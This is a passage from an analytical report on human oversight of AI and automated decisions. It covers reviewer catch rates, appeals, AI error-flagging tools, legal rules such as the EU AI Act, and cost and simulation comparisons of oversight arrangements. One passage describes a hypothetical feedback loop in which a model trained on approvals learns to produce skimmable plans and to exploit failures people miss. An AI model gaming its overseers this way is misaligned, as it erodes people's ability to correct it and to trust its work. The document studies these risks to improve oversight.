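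Another test changes one detail and keeps the rest the same. Worledge and colleagues ran this test on an AI assistant they had built for the court's reviewers. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names typical of different ethnic groups and genders. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between any two groups, which is good evidence that names alone made little difference. It doesn't rule out bias from addresses or spending patterns, which the researchers left for later work.

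### Appeals

Appeals bring in information that an auditor may not have. For example, a customer whose kettle arrived broken knows that it did and has a reason to say so. But somebody has to notice the error, know how to object and think it worth the effort, and customers don't appeal errors in their favour, such as a refund that was too large.

Appeals can miss many wrong decisions if few people file them. One example is Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require approval before treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

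That makes about 374,000 appeals and 306,000 successes, so appeals changed fewer than one denial in ten. The figures don't reveal how many of the other denials were wrong. If all of them were right, the overall error rate was about 10 percent. If they were as weak as the ones that people appealed, it was about 82 percent. The truth is presumably in between, because appeals attract the stronger cases, as with Cigna's denials. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent new documents. (The figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.)

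In January 2026 the government began testing AI-supported reviews in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval. The pilot, called WISeR, covers more than a dozen procedures in six states, and private companies carry out the reviews. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, the companies are paid based on requests that don't lead to a paid claim. As safeguards, a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

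The second safeguard depends on how often patients appeal. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports that a lawsuit revealed 5,944 WISeR denials. If those patients appealed and won as often as people in Medicare Advantage, the companies would lose payment on about 570 of those denials. An audit of a random sample of denials would also cover patients who never appeal. Besides relying on appeals, regulators wrote to four of the six companies within three months of the launch about problems that included backlogs and questionable patterns of denials.

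In the Los Angeles debt cases, only 6 percent of defendants respond, so a court that waited for complaints would have learned very little about the errors the audit found.

### When corrections become training data

A correction can also change the system. The simplest way is to edit its instructions, as developers do with coding agents. A developer who retrains the model instead needs examples, and people's reactions can supply them in two forms:

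- *Corrected answers.* The clerk changes "refuse" to "refund", and the model learns to give the second answer in similar cases.
- *Preferences.* A person chooses the better of two answers, or a developer counts an approval as a good mark. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the main model then learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward.

In the usual version of the second method, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

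P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the agent can write two summaries of a doubtful claim, one that mentions the missing receipt and a confident one that omits it. If hurried clerks pick the confident summary 60 percent of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 higher. The formula does not distinguish careful choices from careless ones, so training makes such summaries more common even though a careful clerk would have rejected them.

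Even a fairly good clerk supplies many bad training examples. If the shop trained on all 1,000 results from the approving clerk who catches 60 percent of errors, 39 would be wrong: 20 errors that the clerk approved and 19 correct decisions that the clerk changed to wrong ones. If a developer trained only on the clerk's 49 changes because they seemed the most informative, 19 of them, or 39 percent, would be wrong.

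Scattered mistakes partly cancel out in a large training set, but consistent ones do not. If the clerk always lets the agent refuse handwritten receipts, the model learns to refuse them.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, training rewards those plans, and the next version of the agent produces more of them, which gives overseers even less reason to look closely. A model might also learn which failures people tend to miss. This loop is a possibility, not a measured result, but it requires only that a developer treat approval as a sign of quality.

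The shop could avoid much of this by training only on decisions that a second person has checked. It could also discard approvals given without opening the receipt. Either rule leaves fewer examples to train on. Before releasing the retrained agent, the shop should still test it on old cases kept out of training.

### Tools that point reviewers to likely faults

Because people miss many errors, developers have built AI tools that flag possible errors for them to check. The tools find a useful share of errors, though that share varies widely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The experiment did not count false alarms.

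False alarms can outnumber real errors among the items a tool flags. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a tool that checks reviewers' comments on scientific papers. Of these comments, 4.8 percent contained a factual error. In a simulation, the comments that the tool flagged were wrong two to three times as often as comments picked at random, so only about 10 to 14 percent of the flags were correct.

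The evidence for the court assistant is better because people used it. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review real debt cases, some with the assistant and some without. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and cited supporting passages. With the assistant, students were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time per requirement.

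The share of defects caught rose too, though less clearly. The reported rates imply that students without the assistant caught 67 of 89 defects (75 percent), and those with it caught 75 (84 percent). Six of the eight additional catches were on one requirement, that the creditor must not ask for more than in the original complaint. The assisted students caught one fewer defect on the requirement about the debtor's address. False alarms changed more, falling from roughly 130 to 70 on the five requirements that had any defects. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, so the effect on court staff with four minutes per case could be larger or smaller.

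What the tool displays also affects how accurately people review AI output. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences written by AI. An AI fact-checker handled the sentences it was confident about, and people handled the rest. Overall accuracy was 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent with this division of work. It rose to 91.3 percent when people also saw evidence that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence led them to rely on the AI too much. But as people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and displays that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

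The remaining danger is in the parts a tool doesn't flag. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, created by deleting information from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a similar result, in which models caught inserted faults six to seven times as often as omissions. People reading an agent's trace also have difficulty noticing omissions, so a person and a tool may well overlook the same gap.

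How much this matters depends on whether reviewers keep reading what the tool has not flagged. Suppose a reviewer without help catches 40 of 100 faults, and catches 90 percent of those that a tool flags:

| | Reviewer still reads the rest with the same care | Reviewer ignores the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool flags 71 faults** | About 76 caught | About 64 caught |
| **Tool flags 30 faults** | 55 caught | 27 caught |

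The good tool helps whether or not the reviewer keeps reading. The weak tool helps a reviewer who keeps reading, but one who stops catches fewer problems than they would with no tool.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a milder version of this in a simulation of American food aid, which counted how many jurisdictions could reach a target for payment errors. When the AI flagged 60 percent of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number fell from 21 to 17 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if ordinary reviews also continued.

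The shop could get the same protection by mixing randomly chosen refunds into the clerk's queue without marking which cases the tool had flagged, so the clerk would have to read each one properly.

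## What makes human oversight effective

Many laws and guidelines require a person to oversee an automated system. They depend on an argument that policymakers rarely spell out:

1. Automated systems make errors.
2. A person can notice the errors.
3. That person can act on them, and will.
4. So adding a person reduces harm.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and when they cited research, they usually did so to express doubts. Green concluded that people can't provide the protection the policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms.

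### Testing the argument

Whether people notice a system's errors depends heavily on the task. In the experiments described earlier, catch rates ranged from 13.6 percent for Anthropic's paid testers to about 84 percent for law students with an AI assistant. Green cites a study of London police officers, who judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also mentions an American child-protection agency whose staff overrode many errors in a risk score.

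In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein criticises researchers for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments and treating oversight as one thing. A person who makes the final decision, one who operates a system and one who supplies a piece of work to it have different employers, powers and duties. The evidence therefore shows only that nobody should assume people can oversee algorithms until this has been tested, not that they can't.

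People who notice an error may still not act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives several examples. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

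The European Commission's research centre also tested whether professionals would correct unfair AI recommendations. According to the EDPS, the centre ran experiments on hiring and lending decisions with 1,400 professionals, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

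Even a person who corrects errors may not reduce harm overall, because they can also change sound decisions. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial difference is hard to defend, but not every override is a mistake, because a judge may know something the score leaves out.

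The argument also depends on making the right comparison. In the first refund example, the clerk's checks cut the agent's errors from 50 to 39. But suppose the shop would never have used the agent without a clerk, and its staff used to get only 25 of 1,000 requests wrong by hand. In that case, having a clerk check the agent raised errors from 25 to 39, because the checks made an unreliable agent seem acceptable.

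Green sees this second flaw in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that must not change any sentence has no use. The score could still be useful if judges treated it like other fallible evidence, accepting it in some cases and rejecting it in others. But they would need to be able to tell which scores to reject, and the court had little evidence that they can.

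Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then get public approval. This is closer to the position of oversight's defenders than it sounds, because they also accept that a person's presence is not enough. Green's critique covers only human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction, so it doesn't apply to audits or to limits set in advance.

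### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power.* The overseer can change the system or its effects. A clerk with a broken halt button only seems to have this power.
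- *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The clerk doesn't need to know how the language model works, but does need to know that it misreads handwritten receipts.
- *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted lacks self-control in this sense, and so does someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.
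- *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. The Robodebt targets undermined this condition.

The first three conditions are also what Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

One list groups 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer into the system's design, the person and the working environment. Some factors affect several conditions for effective oversight at once. Time pressure, for example, usually reduces what overseers can find out, but if they have only a fraction of a second to cancel an action, they also lose the power to change the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a satisfying job could make overseers more likely to have intentions that suit their role, although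 no interface can stop a person who means harm.

The conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting them. An overseer who misses an error presumably didn't know enough or wasn't attentive enough, so almost any failure can be blamed on a missing condition afterwards. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. To find out how well its clerk oversees a system, a shop would still have to plant errors and count how many the clerk catches.

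### From information to intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* builds on these conditions and turns them into questions about a working arrangement. Three concern monitoring and two concern intervention. Cases from earlier sections show how each can fail:

- *Is the information available?* The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado saw little of the wider air picture.
- *Does the overseer detect it?* The Uber operator could have seen the pedestrian through the windscreen but was looking down at a phone.
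- *Does the overseer interpret it correctly?* Some of the programmers who tested an agent's code had evidence of a defect on the screen and did not recognise it.
- *Is the overseer able to act?* This takes authority, skill and willingness. Polish advisers whose managers banned overrides lacked the authority.
- *Is the intervention feasible?* Nobody can halt a command that finishes in a fraction of a second.

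The remedy depends on which step of oversight fails. Training might help a programmer who misreads evidence, but it would not have given the Patriot crew the air picture they lacked.

One person can rarely do all of this, so the framework has at least three layers of oversight. Its main example is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for acute bleeding. The tool marks suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a bleed, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do.

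- *Real-time oversight* concerns single outputs. The radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report before it causes harm.
- *Systemic oversight* concerns patterns. A senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance is drifting. A committee can restrict the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report the problem to the supplier.
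- *Compliance oversight* concerns legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer might use patient reports to require that the supplier retrain the tool.

If the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds, a radiologist who catches one miss may take it for bad luck, while the safety officer would see the pattern in a month of data. But only the radiologist can help the patient in the scanner now, and the safety officer may learn of the misses only if radiologists report them.

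More layers of oversight can also lead everybody to rely on somebody else. When the researchers applied the framework to hiring, they found a risk that two people who were both formally responsible for oversight would each rely on the other. They also applied it to air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that the framework helps people find gaps in a plan, but not that it reduces harm, which is the framework's own standard for effectiveness.

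### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with several exceptions. European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture for a decision to fall outside the article. They have rejected a literal reading, under which the article would not protect someone whose case a clerk had approved without reading it.

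In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions, by having an employee sign a loan refusal.

The remaining problem is to show how heavily a person relied on a system. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. But frequent agreement is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, and a rule that rewarded disagreement would push even a perfect clerk to change sound decisions.

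Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sterz and colleagues find their first three conditions in these rules but little about intentions, because the law regulates conduct and not motives. They also note that Article 14 does not mention understanding the system's inputs.

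These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. They will apply to other high-risk systems from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that the EU only gave itself more time.

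Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, much of the human control comes long before anyone fires. The directive lets commanders exercise their judgment before launch, but it also requires realistic testing and operator training. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

An inspector would look at different things in the shop under each of these rules. Under Article 22, the inspector would ask whether the clerk's part in a refusal was more than a formality. Under Article 14, the inspector would ask whether the agent's design and the shop's staffing let the clerk catch a wrong refusal. (Article 14 probably would not cover the shop's agent, because refunds are not among the AI Act's high-risk categories, but an inspector could still use its standard as a test.) Under the American standard, the inspector would also look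 at the manager who tested the agent and decided where to use it.

### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" became popular in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had agreed on what it meant. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
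- *Tracing.* Its actions can be traced to at least one person, in its design or use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes the people and the organisation around the machine. A person's presence at the moment of decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of control. Suppose the shop's reason for refusing a claim is that the customer isn't owed money. An agent that refuses every handwritten receipt doesn't track that reason, even if a clerk approves each refusal. But a rule that nobody may receive more than they paid does track the shop's reasons, even when nobody is watching.

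The Patriot crew controlled the launch, but tracking failed because the combined system did not respond to the most important fact, that the aircraft was friendly. Tracing is harder to judge. The army had trained the crew to trust the system, so they may not have understood how it could mislabel an aircraft, and it is not clear that anyone else involved did.

The account is useful because it applies to a whole arrangement, not just to one overseer. But somebody has to decide whose reasons count. The shop's manager may want to discourage claims, while customers want the money they are owed, and an agent can't respond fully to both. The account doesn't include a way to measure either condition, so two inspectors could disagree about whether the same shop meets them.

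### Does approval count as oversight?

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. They say that approval by itself is not oversight, because an overseer stands outside the process and an approver is part of it. The international group that met in Singapore in May 2026 takes a broader view and lists approval at set checkpoints as one form of oversight, along with monitoring and batch review.

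This dispute is partly about words. A clerk who has five minutes per request, knows the rules and can refuse will reduce harm whatever the job is called. Approval has an advantage over monitoring, because no request goes through if the clerk is absent. A required click doesn't prove that oversight is effective, as Baum and Laux argue and the Cigna denials showed, but neither does a required dashboard.

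More importantly, Sterz and colleagues argue that running a process conflicts with overseeing it, because the person running it wants it to finish. They give the example of a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who appear weaker. Users of AI agents face a similar conflict at every permission request, because their own work waits until they approve.

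If the roles are completely separated, oversight loses the knowledge of the people who do the work, who know it best. Baum and Laux suggest two ways to keep that knowledge and limit the conflict. An independent person at the systemic or compliance layer can check what the front-line worker does, or the interface can show the worker where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark. The shop could leave approvals with the clerk, and a colleague who isn't responsible for the length of the queue could review a sample of them.

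### Blame without control

Green argues that oversight policies shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match, in the first known American case of its kind. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, investigators would have to reject 24 matches for every correct one.

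The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The conditions for moral responsibility can help show whether such blame is fair. If a forged receipt takes five minutes to detect and the clerk has 29 seconds, the clerk lacks the knowledge that responsibility requires and isn't responsible for missing it. Responsibility can also be shared. The Detroit detective could have investigated further, so some blame seems fair, but that doesn't excuse the people who bought and deployed the system.

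The Uber crash is similar. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, despite its poor safety practices. The operator, who could have watched the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In both cases the operator had some control but was blamed out of proportion to it, so "blame without control" overstates the problem.

Fear of blame can also make oversight worse. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to have been right. Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a report after each override could have the same effect. Clerks can blame the agent when they follow it into a mistake, but not when they wrongly overrule it. The shop could make this fairer by asking clerks to explain a random sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the agent.

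### Does long use of AI erode the skill that oversight needs?

Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use. Mitchell and colleagues go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI weakens the critical thinking and expertise a person needs to check it.

Their evidence includes users' own reports, studies of critical thinking, and a brain-scan experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. The experiment only weakly supports the claim, because people who do less of the writing would probably have less brain activity related to it anyway, and the result doesn't show whether they became worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

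A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors find growths themselves, not how well they check the AI, though they need to be able to see a growth to notice that the AI has missed it.

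Most of this research concerns people who use AI to do their work rather than people whose main job is to oversee it. It is therefore reasonable to believe that heavy use can weaken the skills that oversight needs, but there is much less evidence that oversight itself weakens them. A clerk who oversees the agent and also decides a fifth of the refunds alone might lose very little skill.

One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both positions are guesses about the long run. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that using an explanation requires the same judgment that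 is weakening, and that no display relieves the fatigue of a long session.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. Employers could also watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which an employer could later use to judge performance. Mitchell and colleagues assembled these measures from earlier research and did not test them together.

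A company could test without much difficulty whether clerks lose skill when they only approve an agent's refund decisions. With 60 clerks, it could randomly assign 20 to approve the agent's decisions for six months, 20 to decide refunds by hand and 20 to alternate between the two. All 60 would then check the same 200 decisions, including 20 planted errors. If the approving group caught fewer errors than the manual group at a similar false-alarm rate, that would be good evidence of lost skill. The alternating group's results would indicate whether regular practice prevents the loss.

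## The arrangements compared on the same task

Most of the experiments described so far tested one arrangement on one task, so their catch rates can't be used to rank the arrangements. A fair comparison keeps the task the same and counts staff time as well as mistakes.

### What each arrangement costs the shop

The refund agent again decides 1,000 requests a day and gets 50 wrong. Suppose each error that nobody catches costs the shop £100 on average, and staff time costs 50p a minute:

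daily cost = £0.50 × minutes of review + £100 × errors missed

With no review, the shop loses £5,000 a day.

If staff approve every decision and spend two minutes on each, the review takes 2,000 minutes, a full day's work for more than four clerks, and costs £1,000. With a catch rate of 60 percent, they miss 20 errors, and the total is £3,000. With a catch rate of 20 percent, they miss 40, and the total is £5,000, the same as with no review. Below 20 percent, the review costs more than it saves. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and at that rate the total would be £5,320.

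Now suppose the agent passes 150 doubtful requests to a clerk, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. The clerk spends five minutes on each request and catches 28 of the 35 errors, or 80 percent. The clerk misses the other seven, and nobody reviews the 850 requests that contain the remaining 15. The review costs £375 and the 22 missed errors cost £2,200, so the total is £2,575.

Staff also make new mistakes by refusing good requests. Suppose they do this to 2 percent of the sound decisions they review, at a cost of £20 each. (This is less than the agent's average error costs, perhaps because most of these customers complain and get their money late.) The full costs are then:

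| Arrangement | Staff time | Errors missed | Good requests refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | £5,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Approve everything, catching 60% | £1,000 | £2,000 | £380 | £3,380 |
| Approve everything, catching 20% | £1,000 | £4,000 | £380 | £5,380 |
| Defer 150 requests with 35 of the errors | £375 | £2,200 | £46 | £2,621 |
| Defer 150 requests with 10 of the errors | £375 | £4,200 | £56 | £4,631 |

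Approval is now worth having only if the reviewer catches at least about 28 percent of errors. Deferral is the cheapest arrangement if the agent chooses the cases well, even though it misses two more errors than approval with a 60 percent catch rate. If each missed error cost more than about £480, those two errors would outweigh the time saved, and requiring approval for every case would be cheaper.

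The last row shows what happens if the agent judges its own uncertainty poorly. A random selection of 150 requests would contain seven or eight errors, so an agent whose 150 flagged requests include ten errors does barely better than chance. To beat approval at 60 percent, the flagged requests have to contain at least 26 of the 50 errors.

The shop could easily mistake the last row for a success, because the clerk is as busy as before, still catches 80 percent of the errors in the queue, and finds only eight a day, which makes the agent look accurate. Checking a random 45 of the other 850 requests each day, at five minutes per request, would cost another £112.50 a day. If staff caught 80 percent of the errors in that sample, they would find about six in ten days if the agent was flagging 35 errors a day, and about 17 if it was flagging ten a day.

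The catch rate is the least certain number in these calculations. The assumption that a clerk does better with a shorter list may be wrong, since Yan's participants did not. If the clerk caught only 60 percent of the errors among well-chosen cases, deferral would cost £3,321, barely less than approving everything. A manager also cannot estimate the rate from how busy or confident the staff are, as Dissanayake and colleagues' tests of programmers showed. Even correct finished work is weak evidence that the clerk catches errors, because the agent may have made no mistakes.

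The calculation also treats errors as independent, which understates the value of supervision. A clerk who watches the dashboard for eight hours costs £240 and would have to prevent three isolated errors a day to cover that cost. But if the agent developed a fault that would cause another 100 wrong decisions, stopping it before it made them would save £10,000, enough to pay for about 40 days of watching.

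### A simulated minefield

Singh and Szajnfarber, whose decision tree sorts these arrangements, also used a simulation to compare several of them on one task. The simulation came out of a competition run by SERC, an American defence research centre that works through universities. Seven student teams had to chart a safe passage through a simulated minefield, according to SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025).

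A person or an AI system can make each of the task's two decisions. After a drone scans the roads ahead, the first decision is to classify each road as clear or not clear, with a level of confidence. The second is to choose a road for an unmanned ground vehicle to drive down. The process repeats until the vehicle reaches its destination. *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* compares the task to the Canadian traveller problem, a puzzle in which a traveller finds out that a road is blocked only by reaching it. In this task, the vehicle can't turn back, so it has to clear any mine it meets.

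In the early version, the AI took one minute to assess a road and the human expert took 30. The AI's accuracy varied a lot with the terrain, and the expert's varied less. Driving a road took 20 minutes, and clearing a mine added 40.

The human approver in this version was a simple rule. After the AI classified the roads, the simulated person spent five minutes deciding whether its confidence was good enough. If the AI was no surer than a coin toss, the approver had the road analysed again. The averages were:

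| | Time to cross | Mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| Human approver | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
| People alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

Elsewhere in the same presentation, Singh and Szajnfarber give a time of 67 minutes for the AI alone in the 80 percent of runs where it hit no mine. It hit one mine in 18.4 percent of runs and two in 1.6 percent, an average of 0.216 per run. At 40 minutes per mine, that average adds 8.6 minutes, for a total of 75.6 minutes. The 0.26 in the table doesn't fit this arithmetic and may be a typo for 0.216.

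The presentation also gives two times for people alone, 137 and 212 minutes, without explaining the difference. Hitting mines can't account for it, because people alone never hit one. The approver is 35 minutes faster than people alone on the first figure and 110 minutes faster on the second.

Whether the approver is better than the AI alone depends, as in the shop, on how serious an error is. In this version a mine only caused a delay, and the AI alone was faster despite its mistakes. On the same figures, a mine would have to add about 160 minutes, four times the simulated delay, before the approver was faster. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (2024) explains that the ground vehicle could at first find and clear every mine, and that the organisers left lethality to later stages. Few commanders would accept the AI's mistakes to save 26 minutes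 if soldiers' lives were at stake.

The approver's perfect record may also overstate how well this arrangement would work with real systems. The rule sends back only roads the AI is unsure about. Since the approver never hit a mine, the simulated AI must rarely, if ever, have been confident that a mined road was clear. Real systems make confident errors, which this approver would approve.

### More arrangements, and more minefields

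The competition's organisers later replaced what they called a "toy problem" with a more realistic one. The estimates of human and AI accuracy now came from four test events at two locations, and the mines on the sample map were laid out according to an Army field manual. Times from the early version therefore cannot be compared with results from later ones.

In September 2025 Singh and Szajnfarber presented a larger comparison. They varied the size of the map, the terrain, the density of mines and the confidence of the person and the AI, and measured crossing time, path length, mines hit and classification errors. As baselines, they ran the AI alone and people alone. The other arrangements followed these rules:

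| Arrangement | Decision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI team | Classification | Each classifies the terrain on which it has done better in the past |
| Human approver | Classification | The person reassigns roads on which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, which falls after each correct AI decision and rises by 20 percent after a mine |
| Human-along-the-loop | Classification | The AI passes roads below a fixed confidence threshold to the person |
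| AI-along-the-loop | Classification | The person can hand a road to the AI, and has a "paranoia" level that rises with each "clear" in a row |
| AI-on-the-loop | Classification | The AI overrides the person if it disagrees and is more confident by a 10 percent margin |
| Human approver | Route | The person may substitute a safer route if it takes at most 15 percent longer than the shortest; in another version, the person picks a different road when confidence is low |
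| Human selector | Route | The person chooses among whole routes, or among the next roads when one is not clear |
| Command by veto | Route | The person may reject the AI's fastest road if the next fastest has terrain that the AI classifies with more certainty |
| Executive command | Route | The person tells the AI to be conservative or aggressive |
| Human-along-the-loop | Route | The AI asks the person to choose when the expected times of two or more roads are within ten minutes of each other |

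Mixtures of person and AI did not consistently land between the two baselines, where they would be slower but safer than the AI alone and faster but riskier than people alone. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) describes the trade-offs as often nonlinear and unpredictable.

Singh and Szajnfarber then used analysis of variance, a statistical method that tests whether differences in results are associated with each factor. The arrangement, the environment and the interaction between them all mattered. The interaction is the most useful finding for anyone choosing an arrangement, because it means an arrangement's effect depends on where people use it. Some arrangements did much better or worse relative to the others when the map grew, even though the density of mines and everyone's confidence stayed the same, so a designer who tested only on small maps could pick the wrong arrangement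 for a larger one.

But the simulation used rules in place of people, so it didn't account for people getting tired, misreading a screen or resenting the interruption. The statistically significant results show that the programs behaved differently from one another, but they can't show that people would.

Some of the rules are also more plausible than others. The approver who checks less after each correct AI decision resembles the complacency that Hawley saw in Patriot crews. The person whose paranoia grows with every clear road seems the opposite of the operators Bainbridge described, who stop paying attention when nothing happens. Singh's dissertation found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust between the person and the AI, so a wrong assumption about trust could change which arrangement looks best. The dissertation recommends using such simulations to decide which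 arrangements to test with people, and this simulation can support little more than that.

### Four strategies with real people

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants oversee agents that operate websites and programs through the screen, much as a person would. The participants oversaw the agents on live websites under four strategies, some of them based on a plan. The strategies differed in how the work was delegated and how closely the person stayed engaged while the agent ran.

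The number of harmful actions that get through depends on two things:

harmful actions = problematic actions × (1 − share that the person corrects)

The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often agents took problematic actions than on whether people corrected those actions once they were visible. Agents took problematic actions at a lower rate with plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies did not show equally strong gains in correcting them. Participants did not rate any strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences in their ratings were in trust, and these depended on the context.

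Participants' comments, in interviews or elsewhere, may explain why correction was hard to improve. Whether people stepped in depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgment.

The result on correction is weaker than the result on exposure, partly because people can correct a problematic action only if one occurs. A strategy that prevents most of these actions leaves few chances to measure correction. With 48 participants and four strategies, the study may also have been too small to detect a real improvement.

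The finding still points to a factor that the shop's sums left out, which is how many errors the agent makes. The sums held that number at 50 and changed only how many people caught. If better planning cut the errors to 35, and staff still had to approve everything and caught 60 percent, they would miss 14 instead of 20. To miss only 14 out of 50, they would have to catch 72 percent, which is probably harder. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement is not enough by itself, and that supervision has to reveal the decisive moments in time for people to act.

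### The trade-offs side by side

An organisation can combine mechanisms. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed set limits, planned with the agent, watched it and reviewed its work, and the shop could combine a cap on refunds with deferral and a random audit. A combination helps most when one mechanism catches what another misses, so the last column of the table matters as much as the one before it. The table's entries are judgments based on evidence from different tasks, not measurements from one experiment.

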